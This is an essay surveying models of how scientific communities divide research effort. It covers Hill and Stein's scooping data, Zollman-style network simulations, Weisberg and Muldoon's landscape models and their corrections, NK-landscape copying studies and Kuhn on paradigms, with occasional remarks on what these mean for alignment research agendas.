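Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured how much scientists lose by finishing second. They studied structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. The archive keeps each structure hidden until around the time of publication, so Hill and Stein could find cases in which two or more teams had independently finished the same structure before any could see a rival's. They found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017.

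The losing papers got 21% fewer citations and were nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal, but only 2.6% less likely to be published at all. The loser got 44% of the two papers' combined citations, whereas a strict winner-takes-all rule would give it nothing. Most of the citation gap comes from which journals published the papers, because the difference was only 4% among papers in the same journal. Scooped scientists also received 20% fewer citations to their later work, and scooped novices received 34% fewer.

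These numbers weaken Strevens's explanation. If the runner-up in the 30-researcher example got 79% as much credit as the winner, the split would be 17–13 or 18–12, depending on which program tends to finish first. Either split is almost the same as under Marge. By Dasgupta and Maskin's reasoning, such a mild penalty for finishing second also gives rivals little reason to choose different projects.

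But people choose projects according to what they expect, and structural biologists expect a much larger penalty for being scooped than they actually face. Hill and Stein surveyed 822 of them, who predicted that a scooped paper would get 59% fewer citations. They also put the chance of being scooped between submission and publication at 27%, when it was about 3%. If the researchers in the example expected a 59% penalty, as many as 20 of them would choose program A. That is still short of the best split, so overestimating the penalty only partly makes up for how mild it is.

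The main estimates also cover only teams that had finished their work. Teams scooped earlier have more to lose, because top journals rarely, if ever, accept a paper from a team that was scooped before submitting it, but they also have time to change course. Hill and Stein found that teams scooped after starting their experiments took 1.4 years longer to deposit their structures than teams scooped after depositing. The teams scooped earlier tended to add further structures, and they wrote more about what the protein does and less about its shape. This is some direct evidence that being scooped leads researchers to work on different questions, though only after they have duplicated part of the winner's work.

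### Rushed work

Competition for priority also affects how carefully people work. Hill and Stein's *Race to the Bottom* models scientists who decide whether to take on a project and how long to spend on it. The model predicts that the projects with the most scientific potential attract the most entrants, so scientists rush them the most and do them worst. The archive data fit this prediction. According to Kellogg Insight (2025), a magazine of Northwestern University's business school, scientists in the most competitive races deposited their structures two months faster than those working on lower-priority proteins, and their work was significantly worse.

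Leo Tiokhin and colleagues studied the same pressure with an evolutionary model, which Tiokhin describes in *What institutional reforms will make science more efficient and reliable?* The simulated scientists differ in how large a sample they collect before publishing. Larger samples are more reliable but take longer to collect, which increases the risk of being scooped. Later generations tend to copy the most successful scientists. When the modelers rewarded priority, the population evolved toward small, unreliable studies, and stronger competition made this worse.

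Tiokhin and colleagues also tested reforms. Giving more credit for results that someone else had already published helped, and eLife and the PLOS journals do this through "scoop protection" policies. Making each study harder to start also helped, because it penalized scientists who ran many low-quality ones. Larger rewards for negative results backfired. The model gives the same credit for a negative result regardless of the study's quality, so the best strategy was to run many small studies that find nothing.

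One reviewer told the team that the main results seemed "a bit inevitable given the assumptions". That is fair for the central finding, because if large samples take time and only the first result earns much credit, researchers who use small samples will do better. The results on reforms are less obvious and more useful. They also expose a conflict with the work on project choice. Scoop protection makes careful work safer, but it also reduces the penalty for coming second, which weakens the incentive to avoid what everyone else is doing.

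### A finish line, and credit for crossing it

Strevens's argument, like Kitcher's, applies only where people can tell that a program has succeeded. Structural biology comes close to meeting this condition, because once one team has described a protein's shape, later papers mostly confirm the description. Other fields ask more open questions and use more varied methods, so Hill and Stein could not easily have done their study elsewhere. Where people disagree about what would count as success, as they may in alignment, nobody can say who succeeded first. Researchers then earn credit for whatever colleagues and reviewers recognize as progress, and the popular program may offer more of that credit even when an additional researcher adds almost nothing to its chance of success.

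For the priority rule to spread researchers out, credit also has to go to whoever finishes first, but it often goes to someone better known. Rubin and Schneider argue that credit comes from individual scientists rather than from the community as a single body. Each scientist credits whomever they have heard of, and a reputation builds up from there. For example, the economist Thomas Schelling is famous for a simple model of how neighborhoods become segregated. James Sakoda had developed a more general version in a dissertation some twenty years earlier, and published it in the same journal one issue before Schelling. Schelling later wrote an accessible book, and the model now has his name. Rubin and Schneider's model shows that when some scientists are better connected than others, credit can accumulate with the well connected, and the distribution of researchers can move away from the optimum.

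Hill and Stein's races show how large this effect can be. A high-reputation laboratory that beat a little-known one got 65% of the pair's citations, while a little-known laboratory that beat a high-reputation one got 46%. A researcher thinking of joining a neglected program at a little-known laboratory therefore has to consider that she might win the race and still get less than half the credit.

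## Network models in which sharing fewer results helps

Kitcher and Strevens take each approach's chance of success as given and ask how many people should work on it. Real researchers have to learn those chances from their own and their colleagues' results. An epistemic network models this learning by representing researchers as points, joined by lines along which they share results. The philosopher Kevin Zollman published influential models of this kind in 2007 and 2010. In both, communities that shared fewer results were more likely to settle on the better of two methods. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) calls this the Zollman effect and finds it in far fewer situations than Zollman had expected.

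### Zollman's simulation

The 2010 model is a bandit problem with two methods. One succeeds in 50% of trials and the other in 49.9%, but the researchers know neither figure. The simulation goes like this:

1. Each researcher starts with a random belief about each method's success rate. The belief is a beta distribution, a curve over the possible rates from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. Zollman draws both at random from between 0 and 4. The researcher's estimate of the success rate is α/(α + β).
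2. Each researcher picks the method with the higher estimate and uses it for 1,000 trials.
3. She sees her own results and those of her neighbors in the network. For each method, she adds the successes to α and the failures to β, which is what Bayes' rule requires.
4. The researchers repeat this for 10,000 rounds. The community succeeds if every member ends up on the better method.

Suppose a researcher starts with an α of 1 and a β of 3, so her estimate is 0.25. If she then sees 500 successes in 1,000 trials, her estimate becomes 501/1,004, or about 0.499. One round of results far outweighs her starting belief. But if neither she nor her neighbors try a method, her estimate of it doesn't change.

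The researchers in the model never use the method they consider worse just to learn about it. Zollman defends this assumption by arguing that scientists get jobs and grants for current successes, and that each would rather leave the exploring to someone else.

Zollman compared three networks. In the cycle, the researchers form a ring and each shares results with two neighbors. The wheel adds a researcher in the middle who shares with everyone. In the complete graph, everyone shares with everyone. Researchers in the cycle agreed on the better method most often, followed by those in the wheel and then those in the complete graph. Zollman also tried every possible network of up to six researchers, and those with more connections did worse on average.

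### Why full sharing can end the search

The gap between the two methods is tiny compared with the effect of chance. If one researcher tries each method 1,000 times, the worse method gets more successes about 47% of the time.

Suppose ten researchers form a complete graph, and five of them use each method in the first round. The better method gets only 2,450 successes in 5,000 trials, or 49%. A result this bad or worse happens about 8% of the time. The other method gets 2,495 successes, or 49.9%. All ten researchers see the same results, so they all use the worse method in the next round. Further trials confirm that it works 49.9% of the time. Nobody tries the better method any more, so its record stays at 49%, and the community will almost certainly never return to it.

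Good luck for the worse method does less damage than bad luck for the better one. Everyone may adopt the worse method for a while, but further trials bring its record back down to 49.9%, and the researchers switch if the better method's record is higher than that. A lone researcher choosing between two laboratory methods can also get stuck with the worse one, but in a complete graph one unlucky round can leave everyone stuck with it.

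In a cycle, each researcher sees only 3,000 trials per round, her own and her two neighbors'. A few researchers may give up the better method after an unlucky result, but others in the cycle haven't seen that result and keep using the method. Their results can later lead those who gave it up to return to it.

The trap exists only because the researchers face a bandit problem, in which someone must use a method to produce evidence about it. If they kept getting evidence about both methods whatever they chose, they would eventually discover their mistake. Zollman had in mind cases like stomach ulcers, where most researchers dropped the idea of a bacterial cause after one persuasive study in 1954.

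### Stubborn researchers

A researcher with large starting values of α and β is harder to persuade, because she behaves as if she had already seen many trials. If both numbers are 4, then 8 successes in 12 trials raise her estimate from 0.5 to 0.6. If both are 40, the same results raise it only to 0.52.

Zollman reran the simulation with seven researchers and steadily raised the upper limit on the starting values. The cycle still did best with a limit of 1,000, the three networks did about equally well at around 3,000, and the complete graph was by far the best at 7,000. With the limit at 7,000, the starting belief about each method was worth 7,000 trials on average, so a bad round no longer drove everyone away from the better method. Sharing every result now helped because researchers with such strong starting beliefs need a lot of evidence before they agree.

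Stubborn researchers in a cycle often had not agreed on either method after 10,000 rounds, which Zollman counts as failure. Limited sharing and stubbornness each keep both methods in use for longer, but the two combined keep them in use for too long. Zollman concludes that communities need transient diversity, meaning variety that lasts long enough for people to test the options but ends in agreement.

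Frey and Šešelja note in *What is the Epistemic Function of Highly Idealized Agent-Based Models* that the complete graph overtakes the cycle only because Zollman stops the simulation after 10,000 rounds. If it runs long enough, stubborn researchers find the better method in every network. Together, stubbornness and isolation therefore cause delay rather than permanent error, though the delay may be too long for a field with a deadline.

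### How often less sharing helps

Rosenstock and colleagues mainly tested the 2007 model, which is simpler. Doctors choose between an old drug that works 50% of the time and a new drug that is either slightly better or slightly worse. A doctor who thinks the new drug is worse prescribes the old one and learns nothing about the new one from her own patients. Once every doctor does this, they all permanently stop learning about the new drug.

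They compared the cycle with the complete graph, running each setting at least 10,000 times. They varied the new drug's success rate from 50.1% to 70%, the number of doctors from 4 to 100, and the number of trials per doctor per round from 1 to 6,000.

With ten doctors each running 1,000 trials per round, the cycle's advantage was under two percentage points when the new drug worked 51% of the time, and zero at 52.5% and above. At 52.5%, a batch of 1,000 patients points toward the better drug 94% of the time, compared with 51% when the rate is 50.1%, so misleading batches are too rare for isolation to help. More doctors or larger batches also shrank the effect. Zollman had written that the cycle stays ahead whatever the difference between the methods. Rosenstock and colleagues never found the cycle doing worse, but in most of the settings they detected no difference between the networks.

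The cycle was always slower, however. With 100 doctors and a new drug that worked 50.1% of the time, the complete graph reached the right answer in 99.12% of runs and took 20 rounds on average. The cycle reached it in every run but took 1,977 rounds, almost a hundred times as long, to eliminate an error rate of less than 1%. Doctors who shared everything could have used a small part of that extra time to retest the new drug after rejecting it.

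Rosenstock and colleagues make a similar argument against recommending less communication. The Zollman effect appears when researchers have too little good evidence, and sharing fewer results would leave each of them with even less. It would be better to have some people keep testing both methods, or to require more data before anyone abandons one, because everyone could still use all the results.

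A 2016 model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman supports this. In it, simulated researchers sometimes try the method that looks worse. Rosenstock and colleagues reran the model with eight researchers and found that the cycle did better than the complete graph when the researchers explored 5% of the time, but worse when they explored 35% of the time. Isolation seems to partly substitute for exploration, and unlike exploration, it doesn't require anyone to volunteer for work that looks unpromising.

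### Researchers who take time to switch

Frey and Šešelja changed how the simulated researchers and their theories behave. In their model, the two theories again start with success rates of 0.5 and 0.499, but people who work on the better theory gradually become more successful and people who work on the worse one gradually become less so. They then added three other features, separately and in combination:

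- Criticism: when a rival theory does better than a researcher expected, this helps her see her own theory's strengths or faults, and its success rate moves a little faster toward its final value.
- Inertia: a researcher switches only after the rival has looked better for ten rounds.
- A margin: a researcher treats the theories as equally good unless the rival's estimated success rate is at least 0.1 higher.

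Every community eventually finds the better theory because the gap between the theories keeps growing, so Frey and Šešelja measured how long this took. In groups of 4 to 11, the cycle was faster than the complete graph only if the researchers had neither inertia nor a margin. Otherwise it was no faster, or was slower. They present the full model in *Robustness and Idealizations in Agent-Based Models of Scientific Interaction*, where they conclude that the effect of connectedness depends heavily on context.

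Zollman's finding held up better when they measured how long communities agreed on the wrong theory. They used only runs in which both theories had supporters at the start, as in the history of ulcer research. Communities on the cycle spent less time agreeing on the wrong theory than those on the complete graph, with or without criticism and inertia. But adding inertia could help more than changing the network, and groups with the 0.1 margin never agreed on the wrong theory.

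That last result depends on the growing gap. In Zollman's original model, the two methods always differ by 0.001, so researchers who waited for a lead of 0.1 might never agree. Requiring a margin is a safeguard with little downside only if better approaches eventually pull well ahead.

### Larger communities and semi-isolated groups

Zollman's communities had at most eleven members. In *Group problem solving*, Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2024) simulated communities of 3 to 96 researchers and varied the density of the network, which is the share of possible connections that exist. Each researcher ran one trial per round, using one of two methods that succeed 50% and 49% of the time.

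After 2,000 rounds, less sharing was better in communities of eight or fewer. In communities of twelve or more, the best network density was about 35%, and both very sparse and very dense networks did worse. Sparse networks kept the better method from being abandoned but spread results about it too slowly. After 10,000 rounds, less sharing was better in communities of up to twelve, and the best density for larger ones fell to about 20%. Sharing everything therefore isn't best even in large communities, and the claim that the Zollman effect disappears in them depends on how long they have to learn.

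Networks with similar averages can also differ in risk. In communities of 48, the sparsest networks and networks with a density of 78% both had about 80% of researchers on the better method after 2,000 rounds. In the sparse networks, usually most researchers used the better method and a minority did not, while in the dense ones everyone used it in about three-quarters of the runs and no one did in the rest. A community that can recover as long as somebody is still working on the better method should therefore prefer the sparse network.

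Jonard and colleagues then divided 96 researchers into groups whose members all shared results with each other, with only a few connections between groups. They randomly redirected some of the connections, which created more links between groups without changing the total number of connections. The first few redirected connections helped a great deal. Groups of 12, 16 or 24 did best when about a tenth of the connections had been redirected, and did worse when more were.

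Each of these semi-isolated groups can settle quickly on the wrong method, but they are unlikely to all make the same mistake. If eight groups each had an independent 30% chance of choosing the worse method, the chance that all eight would choose it is less than one in 10,000. The links between groups then let those that chose well correct the others. This works only if the groups' errors are independent. Eight laboratories whose members had the same teachers and read the same early results would get much less protection from being separate.

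### What researchers tell one another

Sharing data and sharing only conclusions have different effects. In *Why Models of Scientific Communication Disagree*, Assaad simulated groups of ten researchers judging whether a hypothesis was true. Each researcher received one piece of evidence in each of 100 rounds, regardless of what she believed. A researcher who exchanged evidence with eight neighbors therefore had 900 pieces instead of 100, and this made groups of unbiased researchers more accurate. When researchers exchanged only yes-or-no verdicts, they generally did worse than if they hadn't communicated at all. They counted a colleague's verdict as new evidence every round, even though it rested largely on old evidence.

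The researchers in Zollman's model also share data, but sharing can hurt them because, unlike the researchers in Assaad's model, they can stop getting relevant evidence once they have all made up their minds.

In *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026) give each simulated researcher two rival theories, phlogiston and oxygen. She keeps a separate set of predictions for each theory and a probability for how much she favors it. She can share the predictions, the probabilities, or both. For comparison, other simulated researchers have only one set of estimates and no record of which theory they favor.

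In one simulation, eight researchers measured how much gas a burning substance took up and eight measured its change in mass. The oxygen theory was true in the simulated world. When the two groups shared only what each theory predicted, the gas group came to favor phlogiston and the mass group oxygen, despite regular contact. When they also shared how strongly they supported each theory, both groups chose oxygen.

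In another experiment, burning substances at first lost mass, as the phlogiston theory predicted, and then began to gain it. After the change, four researchers could see the evidence clearly and twenty could barely see it. The twenty became nearly certain of the oxygen theory by the end of the simulation only if researchers shared their support for the theories. When researchers shared only predictions, the twenty were slower to accept the oxygen theory than when nobody communicated. Support for the oxygen theory also spread faster in a complete graph than in a cycle.

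These experiments show how members of a field can communicate constantly and still not notice that some of them have good reason to change theories. They don't refute Zollman, because the researchers receive the same evidence whichever theory they favor and so can't stop testing one of them. Hallgren and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether it helps to keep a theory that has fallen out of favor. The four well-informed researchers also happened to be right, and if they had been wrong, sharing their support would presumably have spread the error just as well.

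### Copying what looks successful

In Zollman's model, a method's record is an unbiased measure of how well it works, so enough trials will reveal the truth. *Nothing Deceives Like Success* (Louis and Dubova, 2026) drops this assumption. Louis and Dubova ran 2,301 simulations of 20 to 200 scientists exploring an artificial world with patches of regular structure surrounded by noise. Each scientist's theory is a small neural network that she trains on the data she has. Scientists exchange data and copy parts of one another's theories. The simulations varied how strongly the scientists preferred to copy the theories that best fit the available data.

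Louis and Dubova use the term "illusion of understanding" for the gap between how well a theory fits the available data and how well it describes the world. In their model, the gap existed even when scientists did not learn from each other, and it was much larger in more complex worlds. It also widened when scientists had a stronger preference for copying successful theories.

This preference had almost no effect on the average theory's actual performance (correlation −0.05), but it improved the worst quarter of theories (0.36) and harmed the best quarter (−0.57). Scientists dropped bad theories sooner, but they also became too similar to discover much better ones. When an optimization program chose the settings that made theories look most successful, the resulting communities ranked at the 81st percentile for apparent success but only the 32nd for actual success.

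Louis and Dubova argue that copying success is a poor strategy when finding the best solution matters most, but may be a better one when avoiding failures matters most. Both matter in alignment research. Improving the best method could help every careful developer, but the greatest danger may come from the worst method that anyone uses on a powerful system.

The scientists in each run all followed the same copying strategy and held only one theory at a time, and Louis and Dubova warn that the results may have little application to real science. Still, the model shows a danger missing from Zollman's, that even researchers who test an approach extensively can agree on it too early if all their tests are similar.

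### What survives the changes

Less communication helps mainly when a small community is choosing between options that are hard to tell apart and its members drop an option as soon as it falls behind, so it is not good general advice. Frey and Šešelja also report that Borg and colleagues could not reproduce the Zollman effect when they simulated scientists who exchange arguments. Šešelja (2022), in *What Kind of Explanations Do We Get from Agent-Based Models*, argues that simplified models like Zollman's at first show only that a cause could have a certain effect, not under what conditions it would.

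The need for transient diversity has held up better. Rosenstock and colleagues found it in all the network models they discuss, including those in which the network's shape makes no difference. If people learn about an approach only by working on it, somebody has to keep working on it after a disappointing start. Limited sharing is just one way to make that happen. Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2025), in *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks*, compared it with changes to community size, the strength of people's initial beliefs, the way they learn and the weak ties between groups. They found that other changes can also make communities more accurate, but often require a lot of resources.

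Judging by these models, a field could abandon an alignment agenda too soon if the agenda has few researchers and slow, noisy experiments. But every extra result on such an agenda is valuable, so the models are a better reason to keep a second team working on it after a bad result than to withhold that result.

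## Landscape models of mavericks and followers

In Zollman's network models, researchers choose between two methods that everyone already knows about. Most research topics offer far more approaches, many of them nearly alike and most of them untried. An epistemic landscape represents such a topic as a map. Each point is a research approach, nearby points are similar approaches, and a point's height is the scientific value of that approach. In *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Weisberg and Muldoon (2009) used a map like this to study whether researchers should follow their colleagues' approaches or avoid them.

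### The map and the three rules

The map is a grid of 101 by 101 patches whose edges wrap around. Each of the 10,201 patches represents one approach to a single topic. The topic, for example how young children understand pretend play, is about as broad as that of a specialized conference. An approach combines a research question, instruments, a way of analyzing data and background theories. Two smooth hills rise from the grid, one slightly higher than the other. The remaining four-fifths or so of the map is flat and has no value.

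The researchers start at random places on the flat ground and cannot see the hills. In each round, they all move by one of three rules:

- A control ignores her colleagues. She steps forward and compares the new patch with the last one. If it is higher, she takes another step the same way. If it is lower, she steps back and picks a new direction at random. If it is equally high, there is a 2% chance that she takes another step in a random direction.
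- A follower looks at the eight patches around her. If someone has already visited one that is higher than her own, she moves there. Otherwise she moves to an unvisited patch, or stops if there is none.
- A maverick also looks at the eight patches around her, but prefers the unvisited ones and picks among them at random. If there are none, she moves to a higher patch or stops. If her last step took her downhill, she steps back and picks a new direction.

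Visiting a patch costs nothing and always reveals its true value.

Weisberg and Muldoon measured the share of valuable patches that at least one researcher had visited. This share was 17% for 400 followers after 1,000 rounds, 24% for 400 controls after 500 rounds, and 90% for 400 mavericks after only 200 rounds. Ten mavericks reached both peaks in 99% of runs, but ten followers never did, and 200 followers did so in only 12% of runs.

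A few mavericks also seemed to make followers more productive. Adding ten mavericks raised the share found from 7% to 15% in a group of 100 followers, and from 17% to 28% in a group of 400. If the mavericks had only added their own discoveries, the gain should have been no bigger in the larger group. Weisberg and Muldoon concluded that mavericks help followers get unstuck, and that the best community has many followers and a few mavericks.

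Thoma (2015) pointed out in *The epistemic division of labor revisited* that this recommendation doesn't follow from their results, because their model does best when everyone is a maverick. Weisberg and Muldoon argue that mavericks cost more, since followers can borrow techniques and equipment, but their simulation doesn't include costs. The difference in cost would have to be large to change the result. A hundred mavericks found 55% of the valuable patches in 200 rounds, about twice what 400 followers and ten mavericks found in 500. Even if each maverick cost four times as much as a follower, the hundred mavericks would be cheaper.

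### Followers who chased their own tails

In *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015) found a more basic problem in the original code. Followers moved to a visited patch if it was at least as high as their own, whereas the published rule requires it to be higher. When a follower alone on flat ground steps onto a new patch, the only visited patch beside her is the equally high one she just left. She therefore moves back and forth between the two for the rest of the simulation. This programming error trapped most of the followers in such loops, from which a passing maverick could free them.

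The code for the controls had a different fault. It left out their first step forward, so they stood still 98% of the time on flat ground. In the runs where ten controls found both peaks, they took 6,075 rounds on average. Alexander and colleagues found that ten researchers who wandered at random until they hit a hill, and then climbed it, took 249 rounds.

With both rules repaired, the share of valuable patches found after 500 rounds was:

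| Rule | 10 researchers | 100 researchers | 200 researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followers | 7% | 23% | 29% |
| Mavericks | 9% | 37% | 51% |
| Controls | 27% | 74% | 89% |

In the repaired simulations, the controls, who ignore everyone else, do best by a wide margin. They also find both peaks more reliably in groups of only ten. Mavericks still beat followers in larger groups, but by much less than before. This ranking is easier to trust than the exact percentages, because the repaired simulations do not fully match the original ones. After 200 rounds, 200 mavericks had found 75% of the valuable patches in the original simulations but 51% in the repaired ones, even though the errors that Alexander and colleagues identified were in the other two rules.

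Alexander and colleagues also counted the followers' and mavericks' discoveries separately. 100 followers found 23% of the valuable patches without mavericks and 21% with 50 mavericks. The mavericks found 19% alongside 100 followers but only 12% alongside 400, so if anything the followers hindered them. Adding mavericks helps a community of followers because mavericks are better searchers, not because they help the followers find more.

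People can divide labor by working on different approaches, which is what Kitcher and Strevens studied, or by differing in how boldly or cautiously they choose an approach. Weisberg and Muldoon's case for mixing mavericks and followers concerns the second kind of division. The corrected model no longer supports that case, but the correction doesn't affect the case for working on different approaches.

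A group can spread out and cover a lot of ground even if all its members choose in the same way and none is unusually adventurous. Alexander and colleagues simulated a "swarm" of researchers who all swerve away from anyone who comes too close. With 200 members, the swarm found practically all the valuable patches within 500 rounds. The comparison with mavericks isn't quite fair, because swarm members keep moving after they reach a peak and occasionally guess the way uphill.

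### Researchers who see farther

Thoma thinks Weisberg and Muldoon's followers are unrealistic even when they behave as intended. Much of the time they move to patches that someone has already visited, and the model gives no credit for a second visit. Real followers build on earlier work without repeating it, as the economist John Hicks did with John Maynard Keynes's *General Theory*.

Thoma also objects to the model's assumption that researchers move only one patch at a time and see only adjacent patches. If a round lasts two months, the 200 rounds in which 400 mavericks explored most of the hills represent about 33 years. A researcher would then be unaware of any work that she could not take up herself within a few months.

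In Thoma's version, researchers can see and move within a set range, and they come in two new types. Explorers go to the unvisited patch farthest from their colleagues' work, or climb on their own if no colleague has worked nearby. Extractors go to the unvisited patch closest to the best one a colleague has found. Thoma measured how much of the map's total value each group discovered, which gives higher patches more weight.

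With a range of one patch, groups made up only of explorers did best. After 50 rounds, 40 explorers had found 15% of the total value, compared with 8% for a half-and-half group. Extractors could rarely follow a successful explorer because the explorer would have had to pass right beside them. At ranges of three patches or more, mixed groups did best and explorer-only groups did worst. At a range of ten, adding explorers to a group of extractors also made its results vary less between runs. After 150 rounds, the standard deviation was 12.5 percentage points for extractors alone and 3.1 for a group with 40% explorers.

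When researchers could see and move anywhere on the map, mixed groups still did best, but every group was slower than at a range of ten. Once someone found the higher hill, the extractors all went there and neglected the lower one. As in some of Zollman's networks, a community can benefit when its members don't know everything their colleagues are doing.

Mixing bold and cautious researchers can therefore help after all, provided that the cautious ones add something new and can hear about discoveries outside their own specialty. Thoma got the same results on maps with three or four hills. But she compared only explorers, extractors and mixtures of the two, so a community in which everyone followed a single better rule might do as well as a mixed one, or better.

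It is also unclear who would volunteer to explore, since at a range of ten each extractor discovered more than four times as much value as each explorer. Thoma suggests that fame and grants for novel research may compensate explorers for the difference, a role similar to the one Strevens gives the priority rule.

### Rugged landscapes and the cost of copying the best

A landscape with two smooth hills is easy to search, since anyone who reaches a slope only has to keep climbing. Harder problems have many peaks, most of them low. The standard model of such problems is the NK landscape, which biologists developed to study how genes work together. An approach consists of *N* yes-or-no choices, and the value of each choice depends on *K* of the others. If *K* is zero, a researcher can improve each choice separately, and there is only one peak. As *K* rises, changing one choice affects the value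 of more of the others, and the landscape becomes more rugged.

Suppose an approach consists of three yes-or-no choices, and 000 means "no" to all three. Approach 000 scores 0.6, and changing any one choice makes it worse. Approach 111 scores 0.9. Ann uses 000 and Beth uses 110, which scores 0.5 and is one change away from 111. If the other two approaches one change away from Beth's, 010 and 100, score less than 0.5, she will reach 111 by changing one choice at a time and keeping only improvements. But if she first copies Ann, who is doing better, both will be stuck at 0.6 and never discover 111.

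David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated this danger in 2007 with a network of researchers on an NK landscape. The researchers mostly tried small changes to their own approaches, but periodically copied the best approach among their contacts. Sparsely connected communities took longer but found better approaches, because more of their members had time to improve their own before copying someone else's.

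In *Better than Best*, Wu (2023) held the network fixed and varied which approaches researchers copy. Two communities of 100 researchers had the same connections and the same starting approaches on a landscape with 20 choices, which allows over a million approaches. In one community, researchers copied the best approach among their contacts, as in Lazer and Friedman's model. In the other, each researcher copied a randomly chosen contact who was doing better than she was. Between rounds of copying, researchers in both communities tried changing one choice at a time and kept the change if it helped.

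The community that always copied the best was ahead at first and agreed sooner, but the community that copied someone better ended up with higher scores because it explored around several decent approaches before settling on one. Its advantage was especially large in densely connected networks, where always copying the best did much worse and copying someone better still worked well. Wu's rule is a more practical remedy than asking researchers to communicate less, because everyone can still see all the results and nobody has to accept an approach worse than her current one.

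The advantage held in every setting Wu tried in which researchers copied less often than every round. When they copied every round, it sometimes disappeared, because variety helps only if researchers have time to work on the different approaches. Suppose some researchers adopt a mediocre approach and others adopt a slightly better one that is near the best. If the first group finds a fairly good approach before the second has finished looking around, everyone may move to it and miss the best one.

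When 40% of a community copied anyone better and the rest copied the best, the community's final performance fell between those of communities where everyone followed the same rule. Members who copied the best did better early on and just as well in the end, because they were free-riding on the others' exploration. An ambitious researcher therefore has reason to stop copying anyone better, even though that rule is more useful to the community.

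March (1991) found the same conflict much earlier, in a model without a landscape. *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* simulates an organization whose 50 members hold beliefs about 30 facts that none of them can observe. The organization has a code, or official set of beliefs. Members gradually adopt the code's beliefs, and the code moves toward the majority view of the members whose beliefs match more of the facts than the code does.

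When members adopted the code quickly, the organization agreed sooner but ended up knowing less, because the code could improve only by drawing on people who disagreed with it. At the same average learning speed, a mix of fast and slow learners ended up knowing more than a group that all learned at one speed. The slow learners contributed most of the improvement, though the fast learners got most of the benefit.

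New members also helped if everyone adopted the code quickly. They knew less on average than the people they replaced, but some of what they knew was missing from the code. They mattered even more when the facts changed. An organization with no turnover eventually did no better than chance, while one that replaced a tenth of its members each period stayed moderately well informed. March notes that the benefit depends on whom the organization hires, since recruits who already agree with the code add much less.

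### Not knowing how high you are

In a model with two options, a stubborn researcher can keep the better one in use, but on a landscape the best approach may be one that nobody has tried. Landscape models also show how an approach with mediocre results can be valuable because of the approaches next to it, as Beth's was. A field that compares agendas only by their results so far will miss that value.

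Unlike real researchers, the simulated ones always know exactly how good their current approach is. Alexander and colleagues suggest that mavericks could do badly without this knowledge. If the first researcher to visit a peak misjudges it, mavericks will avoid it because someone has already been there. This would do little harm on a smooth hill, where the surrounding patches are nearly as high and would still attract people. On a rugged landscape, the neighboring patches may not indicate that a peak is nearby, and the community could miss it for a very long time. Repeating other people's work would then be worthwhile, and Thoma acknowledges that it helps to detect errors.

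Researchers also don't know the shape of their landscape, and the value of copying depends on it. Alexander and colleagues simulated NK landscapes on which researchers adopted any single change that had improved a colleague's score. Copying could make progress about four times as fast when similar approaches had similar scores, but it made almost no difference when those scores were unrelated, because a change that helps one approach may make another worse. Alexander and colleagues doubt that anyone can tell in advance which kind of landscape a real field is on.

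Weisberg and Muldoon, like Kitcher, assume that everyone working on a topic would judge the value of an approach nearly the same way, but alignment researchers with different goals would not.

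## Why convergence makes a field productive and how it locks in

Landscape models show the harm of agreeing too soon but leave out most of the benefits of agreement. The simulated scientists never have to learn a technique, build an instrument or defend their assumptions. Thomas Kuhn thought agreement on techniques, instruments and assumptions was a large part of why the natural sciences progress so efficiently.

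### What agreement frees researchers to do

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn uses "paradigm" for an achievement that a scientific community accepts as the model for further work. The paradigm supplies shared problems, methods and standards. Kuhn calls research that takes these for granted "normal science".

The chapter *The Route to Normal Science* gives the example of electricity in the early eighteenth century, when there were almost as many theories as important experimenters. Some took attraction to be fundamental, others gave repulsion equal weight, and others thought electricity was a fluid that ran through conductors. In a field like this, each writer has to start again from the foundations, and much of the argument is with rival schools.

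Benjamin Franklin's theory ended most of the dispute among electricians, who could then study a few phenomena in detail with specially built equipment. Charles Coulomb, for example, designed an apparatus to measure the force between charges because he already believed that particles of electric fluid act on each other at a distance. People who had measured electrical forces with ordinary balances had found no simple regularity.

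Kuhn admits that normal science has "drastically restricted vision" and that scientists often resist new theories. He thinks the restriction is worthwhile because it makes people study a small part of nature in a depth they would otherwise never attempt. It also makes failures easier to notice. If researchers have precise expectations and their results keep contradicting them, they have good reason to suspect the paradigm.

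But this history also supports keeping rival schools for a while. Franklin's theory won largely because it explained the Leyden jar, a device that stores electric charge. Members of the fluid school had invented the jar while several schools were still competing, because they thought electricity could be bottled. Electricians agreed after a striking success, so anyone who cites Kuhn in favor of converging on an alignment agenda should be able to point to a comparable success in alignment.

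Electricians also didn't need to agree on everything. From 1759 they divided over whether electricity was one fluid or two, but they soon decided that no experiment could distinguish the two theories. Both sides kept using Franklin's theory and benefited fully from it.

The way normal scientists choose problems is a more serious difficulty for alignment. Kuhn attributes part of their speed to being free to work on problems they have good reason to think they can solve. Engineers and many doctors have to take urgent problems whether or not they have the tools. *Normal Science as Puzzle-solving*, another chapter of the book, compares some urgent problems to a jigsaw puzzle with pieces from two different boxes, which may have no solution. Alignment researchers are in much the same position as the engineers. If they adopted a paradigm mainly to become more efficient, they might get very good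 at solving problems whose solutions don't make AI systems safe.

### Why each user makes a method more useful

Someone who adopts a research method may write software for it, collect data in its format and train students to use it. This makes the method more useful to the next person, an effect economists call increasing returns to adoption. *Path Dependence* uses railways as an example, because a track gauge is more useful to a railway when more of the connecting railways use it.

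In Kitcher's model, crowding eventually drives scientists away from an approach because they have to share the prize. De Langhe and Greiff (2010) argue in *Standards and the distribution of cognitive labour* that this applies only among scientists who share a standard, which means they agree on which problems matter and what counts as a solution. These scientists compete for the prize, but they all benefit when others adopt their standard, because more people then consider the problem important and the prize grows.

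In their model, each scientist has a preference for each standard, which is a random number between 0 and 1. In every round she contributes to the standard with the highest value of

preference + *c* × the standard's share of recent output

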